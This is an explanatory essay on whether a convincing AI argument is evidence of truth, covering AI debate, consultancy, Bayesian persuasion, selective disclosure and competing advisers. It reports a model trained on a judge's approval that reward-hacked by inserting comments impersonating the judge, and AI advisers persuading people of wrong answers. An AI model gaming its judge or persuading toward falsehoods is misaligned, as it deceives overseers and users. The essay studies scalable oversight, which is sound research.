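# When the persuasiveness of AI arguments is evidence of truth

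## What it means for a convincing argument to be evidence

People ask AI systems many questions whose answers they can neither work out nor check themselves. They then rely mostly on the argument that comes with the answer, and if they find it convincing, they conclude that the answer is right. Researchers who study how to supervise capable AI systems have tried to turn this inference into a method. They have AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and take the judge's verdict as a sign of which answer is true. The method works only if true answers tend to convince the judge more often than false ones, which depends on who is arguing, the rules and the judge.

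Suppose someone is asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They guess, then spend a few minutes exchanging messages with an AI adviser that takes the other side. The adviser calculates that Mount Everest would be 0.15 millimetres tall at that scale and argues from that figure. The person can't check it, finds the reasoning good, and switches. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) put this question, among others, to about nine hundred people in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and the figure for Everest comes from their AI adviser. The correct figure is about 0.04 millimetres. The adviser was still defending the correct answer, because the researchers had told it to. In other conversations they told it to defend a wrong answer, and it usually did.

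A person's belief, the fact that they came to hold it, and what a developer may do with that fact are three separate things. The belief may rest on a step the person checked, on the adviser's fluency, or on a hunch that such advisers are mostly right. An outsider can observe and count how often people are convinced without following the argument, much as a doctor counts positive test results. To use this as evidence, the outsider needs to know how often this sort of adviser convinces this sort of person when the answer is true, and how often when it is false. The person can take the outsider's view as well, by asking how likely they would have been to end up convinced if the answer had been wrong.

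A developer can also use a judge's conviction as a training reward, which makes an AI system more likely to write whatever convinces the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. A model wrote a solution, a weaker model judged it eight times, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. When the judge heard from only one speaker, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Training on conviction changes how well conviction tracks truth, so a developer can learn little about the trained model from even a careful measurement made beforehand.

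### How much a conviction is worth

The outsider's question has an exact form. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A persuader is anyone, human or AI, who gains when the judge reaches a particular conclusion. Suppose an AI persuader convinces the judge 80% of the time when it argues for a true answer and 60% of the time when it argues for a false one. The likelihood ratio when the judge is convinced is then 80/60, or 4/3. An outsider who starts at 50% moves only to about 57%, even if the judge is completely convinced. A failure to convince is stronger evidence. It happens 20% of the time with true answers and 40% of the time with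 false ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1/2, and the outsider's probability drops from 50% to 33%. If the persuader succeeded 80% of the time with both true and false answers, the ratio would be 1, and convincing the judge would be no evidence of truth, however confident the judge felt.

Persuasiveness is how often, or how far, a persuader moves the judge towards its assigned answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) measures it by how often the judge picks the answer a model argued for, which requires no answer key. The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. It is 20 points in the example, and computing it requires knowing which answers are true.

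Two persuaders can have the same truth advantage even though success is much stronger evidence of truth for one than for the other. A persuader that convinces the judge of 30% of true answers and 10% of false ones has a truth advantage of 20 points, and its success has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises an even prior to 75%. On a balanced set of questions, the judge would be right 60% of the time with any persuader that has this truth advantage. The judge is right when a true answer convinces or a false one fails to, so accuracy on such a set is one half plus half the truth advantage. Persuaders with the same truth advantage can still differ in how much evidence their successes and failures each provide, and a persuader that succeeds nearly every time provides little evidence of truth when it does.

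The 80 and 60 in the example are close to rates that Jones and colleagues measured. Their participants answered questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Across four experiments, when the AI disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, it won 82% of the time if its answer was true and 60% if it was false. In the last conversation the rates were 81% and 78%. Much of this narrowing seems to come from the choice of question, because people who know little about a question are less able to catch a falsehood. In two of the three experiments that supplied those last conversations, the researchers had picked the question the participant felt least sure about. In their fitted model, the truth advantage was about 1 point for participants who were 50% confident in their first answer and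 about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

In the fourth experiment the researchers also had human participants play the adviser. These won less often than the AI, and their wins were worth more:

| Persuader | Convinces when true | Convinces when false | Likelihood ratio of a conviction | Probability that the answer is true, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
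| AI, first conversation | 82% | 60% | 1.37 | 58% |
| AI, last conversation | 81% | 78% | 1.04 | 51% |
| AI, last conversation, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Human, last conversation, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |

In the fourth experiment, the difference between the human and AI advisers' truth advantages was not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive.

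A judge is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, they are right 80% of the time, so an outsider with no other information can adopt the judge's confidence as their own. In the worked example, a calibrated judge who started at even odds would report 57% confidence after being persuaded. Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful, because a judge who answers "50%" to every question is perfectly calibrated when half the claims are true, but doesn't help anyone tell which ones are.

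The last conversation in Jones and colleagues' first experiment raised participants' average confidence from 21% to 76% but did not make them more accurate, as the share who were right went from 51% to 47%. The researchers treat 0% on their scale as a toss-up between the two answers, so 76% amounts to expecting to be right about 88% of the time, far more often than participants were.

### Consultancy and debate

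In what researchers call consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The billiard-ball conversation is effectively a consultancy. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before the same judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The idea of supervising AI by debate goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In its game, two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge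 hears only this one line of argument, not a full comparison of the two places. If both agents are strong, each step is the best reply available, so the outcome of that line stands in for all the arguments they could have had.

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". To see why this might be true, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, which the judge could never count. Alice must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth at the start. Irving and colleagues prove that, with an idealised judge and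 two perfect players, debate can settle every problem solvable with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than what such a judge could settle alone.

None of that establishes the claim for people, or for the questions people care about, and Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In their own small test, two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed by revealing six of its pixels, and the classifier judging them scored 88.9%, compared with 59.4% on random pixels. They also worry that a judge may believe whatever suits their prior opinion or fail to follow the debate, and one of their headings reads "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe the problem in a way that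 can be studied. Because a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer, they propose measuring a debate's design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is.

### What to ask of an arrangement

Whenever someone treats a judge being convinced as evidence, three questions apply: who chose the side to argue and the evidence to present, who can reply, and what the judge can check or correct for.

The side an AI argues for can be evidence when the AI chose it. Jones and colleagues assigned their AI a side, so any evidence had to come through the conversation. In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also lets the models choose. One model writes a solution and defends it, and a critic decides whether to agree. The judge learns something from a capable model's choice of answer,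 provided the model was trying to be right. A persuader may also design the inquiry or pick which true facts the judge sees.

An opponent can help by making judges less likely to accept false answers. Elasky and colleagues compared their debates with a consultancy, in which the same model defended its answer without a critic. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after an exchange between AI systems. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with consultancy. Some AI judges became more accurate and others less.

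An opponent can also partly protect a judge whose verdicts serve as reward, but it can mislead the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic who earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost, the solver's accuracy peaked about two points higher and held up much better as training continued. This worked only under a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic won nearly every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured length.

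Whether a convincing argument is evidence depends partly on the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the two pairings where debate had no effect, the judge checked far less after seeing the critic's objections and mostly summarised the arguments it was given.

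A judge who can't check anything might still take the persuader's record into account, but only if they know it. When Jones and colleagues told participants after each conversation which answer had been correct, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row won 61% of last conversations, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Participants who got no feedback still rated the reliable AI as having made fewer mistakes, but this didn't affect which AI they followed.

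## A prosecutor who designs the investigation

A persuader's record helps a judge because it gives some indication of what the persuader would have said if the truth had been different. An exact description of how the persuader produces evidence would be better than a record. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that even when a judge has this description and reasons about it without mistakes, the persuader can get the verdict they want much more often than it is correct. Economists now use the paper's title for a family of models in which a persuader commits in advance to a way of producing evidence, and a rational judge who knows the method updates on the result.

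In their courtroom example, a prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both of them know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

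With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with something in between, an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, it works out like this:

| | "Guilty" report | "Innocent" report | Total |
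|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She isn't making a mistake. Each defendant with a "guilty" report is as likely to be guilty as not, which just meets her standard. The prosecutor arrives at 3/7 by adding innocent people to the "guilty" group until it can hold no more. With 31 of them, guilt would be less likely than innocence and she would acquit the whole group. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. A prosecutor who didn't want to rely on this could stop at 29.)

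The "guilty" report is real evidence. The investigation always produces it if the defendant is guilty and produces it with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3. This raises the odds of guilt from 3:7 to 1:1. An outsider who hears only that this judge convicted someone should also move from 30% to 50%. The judge is calibrated, since she is 50% sure that the people she convicts are guilty, and half of them are.

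Even so, the investigation doesn't help the judge. She is right about 70 defendants, the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. The investigation replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. Half the people she convicts are innocent, so acquitting them all would have been right just as often.

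This prosecutor also has a large truth advantage. He convinces the judge of 100% of true accusations and 43% of false ones, a gap of 57 points. If half the defendants were guilty, his reports would make her right 79% of the time. Here they don't help her, because innocent defendants outnumber guilty ones by more than two to one. So a truth advantage measured on balanced questions can overstate how useful a persuader is on questions where the answer it favours is usually false.

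A stricter judge gets better evidence but no more benefit, because the prosecutor gives her just enough to meet whatever standard she sets. Suppose she minds a wrongful conviction nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal, and so convicts only if she is at least 90% sure of guilt. The prosecutor then has to design an investigation that falsely accuses only 1 in 21 innocent people. Its "guilty" report has a likelihood ratio of 21, and of the 33 or so people she convicts, 30 are guilty. But the three and a third wrongful convictions, each nine times as bad in her view, exactly cancel the 30 wrongful acquittals she avoids.

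### The average belief stays where it was

Nobody can raise a rational judge's belief in guilt on average. Before the investigation, she knows which reports are possible and how likely each one is. If she expected to end up more confident of guilt on average, she should already be more confident. In the example, she ends at 50% with probability 0.6 and at 0% with probability 0.4, which averages to her prior of 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of beliefs with this property "Bayes plausible". They also prove the converse, that some investigation produces any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior.

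The prosecutor therefore has to choose a spread. He can benefit from one because the verdict doesn't change smoothly with the judge's belief. He loses nothing when her belief falls from 30% to 0%, since she was going to acquit anyway, but he wins a conviction when it rises to 50%.

The rule about averages also limits how often anyone can persuade a rational judge. The probability that her belief reaches some threshold is at most her prior divided by the threshold. A judge who starts at 30% can reach 50% at most 60% of the time, and 90% at most a third of the time. If judges who start at 30% end up above 90% in half of all cases, an outsider can tell, without knowing whether the claims are true, that the judges are misreading the evidence.

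Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best spread with a picture. Draw a graph with the judge's belief in guilt along the bottom and the prosecutor's payoff up the side. The payoff is 0 up to 50%, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. An investigation with two possible reports picks two points on this graph. Join them with a straight line, and the height of the line above the prior is the prosecutor's average payoff. The best line runs from the point at belief 0 to the corner at belief 50%, and above 30% its height is 0.6. For any other payoff, imagine stretching a string tightly over the top of the graph. Writing *v* for the original graph, *V* for the string, *μ* for the judge's belief after the report and *μ₀* for the prior, the best the persuader can do is

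*V*(*μ₀*) = the maximum of E[*v*(*μ*)] over all investigations with E[*μ*] = *μ₀*

where E means the average over possible reports. The persuader gains from designing the evidence exactly when the string lies above the graph at the prior. If his payoff rose in a straight line with the judge's belief, the string would lie flat on the graph, and no investigation would help him. If the graph curved upwards throughout, so that certainty was worth more than its share, his best choice would be to reveal everything.

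### Commitment and cheap talk

The prosecutor gets his 60% only because he is committed. He chooses the investigation before he knows how it will turn out, the judge sees what he chose, and he can't distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is close to how some institutions work. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and they will volunteer unfavourable evidence without being required to. Major medical journals will consider a trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone. Kamenica's survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) adds a school with a public grading policy. Employers know how the school turns ability into grades, and the school chooses grades coarse enough to help its weaker students.

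The prosecutor has no reason to order another test, whichever result he gets. After an "innocent" report, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent, and further evidence can't change her mind. After a "guilty" report, she is already going to convict, so another test could only lose him the case. The outcomes would be the same even if he could hide the result, as long as he couldn't fake it and the judge knew which investigation he had ordered.

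Suppose instead that the prosecutor privately learns the truth about each defendant, then makes a statement that nobody can check and faces no penalty for lying. Economists call this cheap talk. He would say "guilty" every time. The judge knows this, ignores him and acquits everyone, so the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. Commitment is therefore valuable to the persuader, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can give him more than full commitment does. The judge is right about 70 defendants with or without commitment.

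Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested these predictions on 384 undergraduates at New York University. One ball was drawn from an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. In each pair of players, the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly. Before the draw, the sender announced a rule, such as saying "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The computer used the announced rule with a probability that the researchers set at 20%, 80% or 100%, and otherwise used the revision. In some sessions senders could lie, and in others they could only tell the truth or send a blank message.

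The researchers measured how informative the messages were by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect reasoner would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the colour.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can only withhold: predicted | Senders can only withhold: observed |
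|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, being bound by an announced rule led senders who could lie to convey more information and senders who could only withhold information to convey less. Receivers partly understood the effect of commitment. When the announced rule made a "red" message a good reason to guess red, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the rule was certain to apply than if it applied only 20% of the time.

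The effects differed in size from the theory's predictions, most of all under full commitment. There, senders conveyed less than half as much information when they could lie, though the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment at all, which they call commitment blindness. Such senders claim "red" every time if they can lie, and tell the receiver everything if they can't. Even at the theoretical figure of 0.50, a receiver who faces the optimal sender guesses right two times in three, the same as someone who always guesses blue.

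### How much an AI adviser might leave its user

In the courtroom example, the judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much better a user could do when the adviser is an AI that knows many things the user doesn't. In their model the world is a string of bits, like the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The user guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string and tries to make the user guess 1 as often as possible. It commits to a signalling scheme, a rule for turning what it sees into messages, and the user knows the rule. With a single bit that has a 30% chance of being 1, the model reduces to the prosecutor's problem.

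Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI does what is best for itself, the user's expected score is at most halfway between the score from guessing without help and a perfect score. A user who guesses can expect to get at least half the bits right, so the AI can raise the expected score by a factor of at most 3/2.

The proof begins by adding up the two players' points. If a bit is 0, either the user scores by guessing 0 or the AI scores because the user guessed 1. If the bit is 1, both score or neither does. Their combined score is therefore at most the number of bits plus the number of 1s, so each point the AI secures lowers the limit on the user's score by one.

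The AI can always do quite well by drawing a decoy string at random from the same distribution as the real one and showing the user both strings without indicating which is real. Any bit that is 1 in either string then has at least a 50% chance of being 1 in the real string, so the user guesses 1. The AI's best scheme must do at least as well as this, which is enough to hold the user at or below the halfway mark.

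A user may not reach this ceiling. For the prosecutor's judge, the ceiling is 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and a perfect score, but she still gets 0.7. The user also gains nothing with any number of bits if they are independent of one another, because the AI runs the prosecutor's scheme separately on each bit. If the bits are almost independent, the possible gain is correspondingly small. A user who knows the scheme is guaranteed only to do no worse than they would alone, because they can always ignore the AI.

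Correlations between the bits can help the user, because the AI can't mislead about one bit without revealing something about others. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six bits and six possible strings. The user expects to guess 3.1 bits correctly without help and 3.9 under the AI's optimal scheme, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the AI's four messages, which it sends a fifth of the time, leaves two possible strings that agree on four of the six bits, so the user learns those four for certain. If the bits were independent but individually just as likely to be 1, the AI could get the user to guess 1 for 5.8 bits on average. The correlations reduce this to 5, and the user gains the 0.8 difference.

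Nobody yet knows the true ceiling, which lies between 39/31 and 3/2. These figures are optimistic for the user because, when several schemes are equally good for the AI, Yachbes and Tardos count the one that the user likes best.

### Adding a rival investigator

Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order any test, and the judge sees all the results. The prosecutor's "guilty" group contains 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. If the defence lawyer proves that one person in it is guilty, 29 guilty people and 30 innocent ones remain. The judge acquits all 59, and the number of convictions drops from 60 to 1. The prosecutor could have prevented this with a test that clears one of the innocent people, because the remaining group would then be evenly split and the judge would convict. One of the lawyers always has a reason to split a group that mixes guilty and innocent people,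 so neither runs out of useful tests until everyone has been separated. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits the other 70.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, work out when, in general, rivalry has this effect. Opposed interests are not always enough, or even relevant. In their opening example, two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for each consumer. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if the better one is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each firm can reveal how well its own drug works for each consumer or reveal nothing. If neither reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so neither reveals anything. If the firms had colluded to maximise their joint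 sales, both would have revealed everything, and consumers would have been better informed.

The problem arises because each firm can test only its own drug. If each could also test its rival's, it would want to, and full revelation would be an equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting "Blackwell-connected" if each persuader, whatever the others reveal, can add on its own exactly the information needed to reach any more informative result that the group could have produced together. They prove that collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the persuaders want, if and only if the setting has this property.

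Suppose colluding persuaders would reveal more than competing ones do. Then at least one of them must prefer the colluders' result, or they wouldn't have colluded on it. In a Blackwell-connected setting, that persuader can produce it alone by adding information, and would already have done so. Collusion therefore can't reveal more than competition in such a setting, but the two may reveal different things, with neither revealing more than the other.

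They get a stronger result for persuaders whose interests are strictly opposed, meaning that their payoffs always add up to the same total and no two different outcomes leave all of them equally happy. If there are at least two such persuaders, all of them can run the same tests, and the setting is Blackwell-connected, they reveal as much as the available tests allow. The judge then learns the whole truth if some available test reveals it.

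The conclusion depends on assuming that tests take no resources to run, that the persuaders choose them at the same time, and that they have no private information when they choose. When persuaders take turns, each may stay quiet for fear of provoking the others to reveal something worse. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no persuader can drown out the others with useless messages. That assumption failed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

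### Advisers whose biases cancel out

Unlike two opposing lawyers, AI advisers from different companies may all serve the user's interests to some extent, with different biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this partial alignment can be enough. Its model extends Bayesian persuasion to conversations of several rounds between one user and several AI advisers. Each developer commits to how its adviser responds, as it does when it releases a model with fixed weights, and the user knows how each adviser responds.

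Their condition is that the user's goals lie in the "convex hull" of the advisers' goals, meaning that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, matches the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. The weights can't be negative. No single adviser's goals need to be close to the user's. If the match is off by at most *ε*, then in every equilibrium the user's payoff is at most 2*ε* lower than it would be with a perfectly aligned adviser. This first result requires that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best possible choice.

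One of their illustrations is a doctor who consults AI models that prefer the drugs of particular companies. Suppose only one of two drugs, A and B, is right for the patient, and A is right 30% of the time. Two advisers know which is right. Each gets 1 point if the patient receives the right drug. One also gets 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes A, and the other gets 2 points whenever she prescribes B. If the doctor consulted only the adviser that favours A, it would use the prosecutor's strategy and recommend A 60% of the time. The doctor would then be right 70% of the time, no more often than if she always prescribed B.

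That can't last when both advisers are available. Whatever the doctor prescribes, exactly one adviser collects the 2 points, so the two payoffs always add up to 2 plus twice the patient's benefit. While the doctor is right 70% of the time, the total averages 3.4. If either adviser told her the truth every time, it would be 4. Honesty raises the total, so at least one adviser must gain from it. Here, the adviser that favours B would raise its average payoff from 1.5 to 2.4, so it would tell her the truth. The proof by Collina and colleagues generalizes this argument.

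The argument fails if the biases point the same way. If both advisers earned the bonus for drug A, no weighting would cancel it. Both could settle on the prosecutor's scheme, and neither would gain by exposing the other. Differences between the advisers' biases protect a user who consults several of them, so a second adviser with the same sponsor adds no protection.

Collina and colleagues also study a case where the doctor tests all the advisers, then deals only with the one that serves her best. The guarantee still holds, and it no longer depends on whether a perfect adviser could have led her to the best possible choice. An adviser she doesn't choose has no influence on her decisions, so if she were doing badly enough, at least one adviser would want to win her over by offering to serve her as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would.

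They also checked whether real models satisfy the condition. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfectly aligned advisers. The best weighted combination of the 100 had an error about 52% smaller than the best single adviser. With film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

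This is evidence that the convex hull can contain something close to a person's preferences, but it is weaker evidence about whether advisers would compete in the way the theorem requires. Collina and colleagues tested that only by simulating the selection game on small tables of payoffs, with up to six advisers and no conversations involving language models or people. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually did significantly better with two advisers than with one.

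### Real advisers

The judge in these models always does at least as well as she would with no adviser, because she knows the signalling rule. Suppose the courtroom judge believes that the investigation falsely accuses 3/7 of innocent people, but the prosecutor has secretly switched to one that accuses everybody. She convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30 of them, whereas she would have been right about 70 if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone. She can't detect the switch from any single report, and would need to see enough of them to notice how many are "guilty".

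People who use AI advisers are in a similar position. A developer that releases a model with fixed weights has in one sense committed to a rule, but users can't read the rule from the weights. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn it indirectly, from which product they are using and how it has answered before. Jones and colleagues' experiment showed that this takes feedback on whether the answers were right. Developers also replace their models, and an adviser that remembers its users may behave differently from one conversation to the next. Collina and colleagues accept that theoretical models without commitment, which are closer to cheap talk, may fit such advisers better.

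The models also assume that judge and persuader share a correct prior. A judge who is wrong about it can be much less accurate. If the courtroom judge thinks that 40% of defendants are guilty when the figure is 30%, a prosecutor who knows this can falsely accuse two thirds of the innocent ones and still bring her belief in a defendant's guilt to 50%. She then convicts about 77 people out of 100 and reaches the correct verdict for about 53 of the 100. A court might be able to estimate the prior from past cases, but someone who asks an AI an unusual question may have no past cases to go on.

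The assumption of unlimited reasoning is the furthest from situations where people need AI advice. Collina and colleagues relax part of it by modeling a user who picks better actions more often but not always the best one. They still get an approximate guarantee, under further conditions on what the user and advisers know, but the user must draw the correct conclusions from everything the advisers say. They also note that the equilibria they rely on are computationally hard to find, even in simpler games.

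A judge with unlimited reasoning could learn new facts from a persuader, such as the result of a forensic test, but not from an argument that only works out what follows from facts she already has, because she would have worked it out herself. In the prime-counting debate, she would know the number of primes before either debater spoke.

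## A seller who chooses which true facts to show

The prosecutor had to choose his tests before he knew their results, and then report whatever they showed. Most persuaders have more freedom, because they have already looked through the facts and can mention only the ones that help them. If the judge can check each fact, the persuader can't make any up, but he can still mislead her by leaving others out.

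Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, describes such a persuader in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two boxes holds a diamond, and a "clever arguer" is hired to sell box B. Before looking for reasons, he writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. Then he fills the space above with signs that favour box B, such as its blue stamp, and leaves out those that favour box A.

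The conclusion at the bottom of the sheet is not evidence, because he would have written it whatever was in the box. The blue stamp is harder to dismiss, because it is really there and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky asks what a buyer should make of such signs if she can't look at the box herself. If every true statement has to raise her confidence, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything.

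His answer is that she should update on the fact that a speaker with this purpose, choosing in this way, told her about the stamp, not on the stamp alone. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host then opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. What the contestant should infer from the empty room depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If he always opens an empty room that she didn't pick, she should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the money, she should stay with door 1.

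### Three signs out of ten

Selected evidence consists of true facts that a persuader shows because they favour one conclusion, while leaving out others. A naive judge treats these facts as if someone had drawn them at random, whereas a selection-aware judge takes into account who chose them and how.

Suppose a box has ten signs that bear on whether it contains a diamond. Each sign is independently favourable with probability 0.6 if there is a diamond and 0.4 if there isn't. The buyer starts at even odds. The seller has checked all ten signs, has time to show three, and shows three favourable ones.

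A naive buyer gives each sign a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Three signs together have a ratio of 1.5³ = 3.375, which raises her belief in the diamond to 77%.

A buyer who knows that the seller chooses which signs to show asks how often he could find three favourable ones among ten. He can do it 98.8% of the time if there is a diamond and 83.3% of the time if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.988/0.833, or about 1.19, so her belief that there is a diamond rises only from 50% to 54%. The signs are weak evidence because a seller can usually find three even when there is no diamond.

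If only three signs exist, the figure of 3.375 is correct, since the seller can show three favourable ones only when all of them are favourable. The same three facts are therefore worth very different amounts, depending on what the seller had to choose from:

| How the buyer came to see three favourable signs | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Only three signs exist, or chance picked the three | 3.375 | 77% |
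| The seller picked them from five | 2.15 | 68% |
| The seller picked them from ten | 1.19 | 54% |
| The seller picked them from twenty | 1.004 | 50% |
| The seller showed every favourable sign out of ten | 0.20 | 16% |

In the last row the buyer knows that the other seven signs are unfavourable, so the four surplus bad signs outweigh the good ones.

The naive buyer also breaks the rule about average beliefs from the courtroom example. When half of all boxes hold diamonds, a seller with ten signs can show three favourable ones for 91% of boxes, and each time the naive buyer becomes 77% confident that the box holds a diamond. A rational buyer who starts at 50% can reach 77% for at most 65% of boxes.

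A persuader with enough facts to choose from can move a naive judge's beliefs as far as he likes. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand flips, it will land tails about a hundred times. A reporter who mentions only those flips can convince a listener who thinks she is impartial that the coin strongly favours tails. If the listener is deciding whether the coin lands heads 99% of the time or tails 99% of the time, each reported tails multiplies the odds he gives to the wrong answer by 99.

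The opposite mistake is to throw out everything a partisan says. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. Someone who has followed a dispute for years, and knows the best arguments on her own side, has no reason to think an opponent is hiding facts in her favour that she doesn't already know. For her, the blue stamp counts against her view. Someone who hears one side of a question for the first time has much more reason to wonder what is missing.

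### When silence gives the seller away

Now suppose the seller has time to show all ten signs, and the buyer knows he has checked all ten. If all ten are favourable, he will show them all, because showing fewer would make his box look worse. The buyer can then conclude that anyone who shows fewer than ten favourable signs doesn't have ten. Among the remaining sellers, one with nine has the best box, so he has the same reason to show all nine. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, down to a seller with no favourable signs, who has nothing to gain by speaking. The buyer can therefore infer that a silent seller has none.

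Economists call this unravelling and usually credit it to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and the other Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. The buyer ends up correctly treating every missing sign as unfavourable. If she sees three favourable signs, her estimate of the chance that the box holds a diamond drops to 16%, as it would if she had inspected the box herself. This lets her judge correctly whether a box holds a diamond about 73% of the time, as well as anyone could from ten such signs.

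The result needs several conditions:

- The buyer can verify the facts. If the seller could invent favourable signs, his statements would be cheap talk.
- The seller has the facts, and the buyer knows that he does.
- The buyer is sceptical, meaning that she reads silence as bad news.
- The seller can show everything at no cost.

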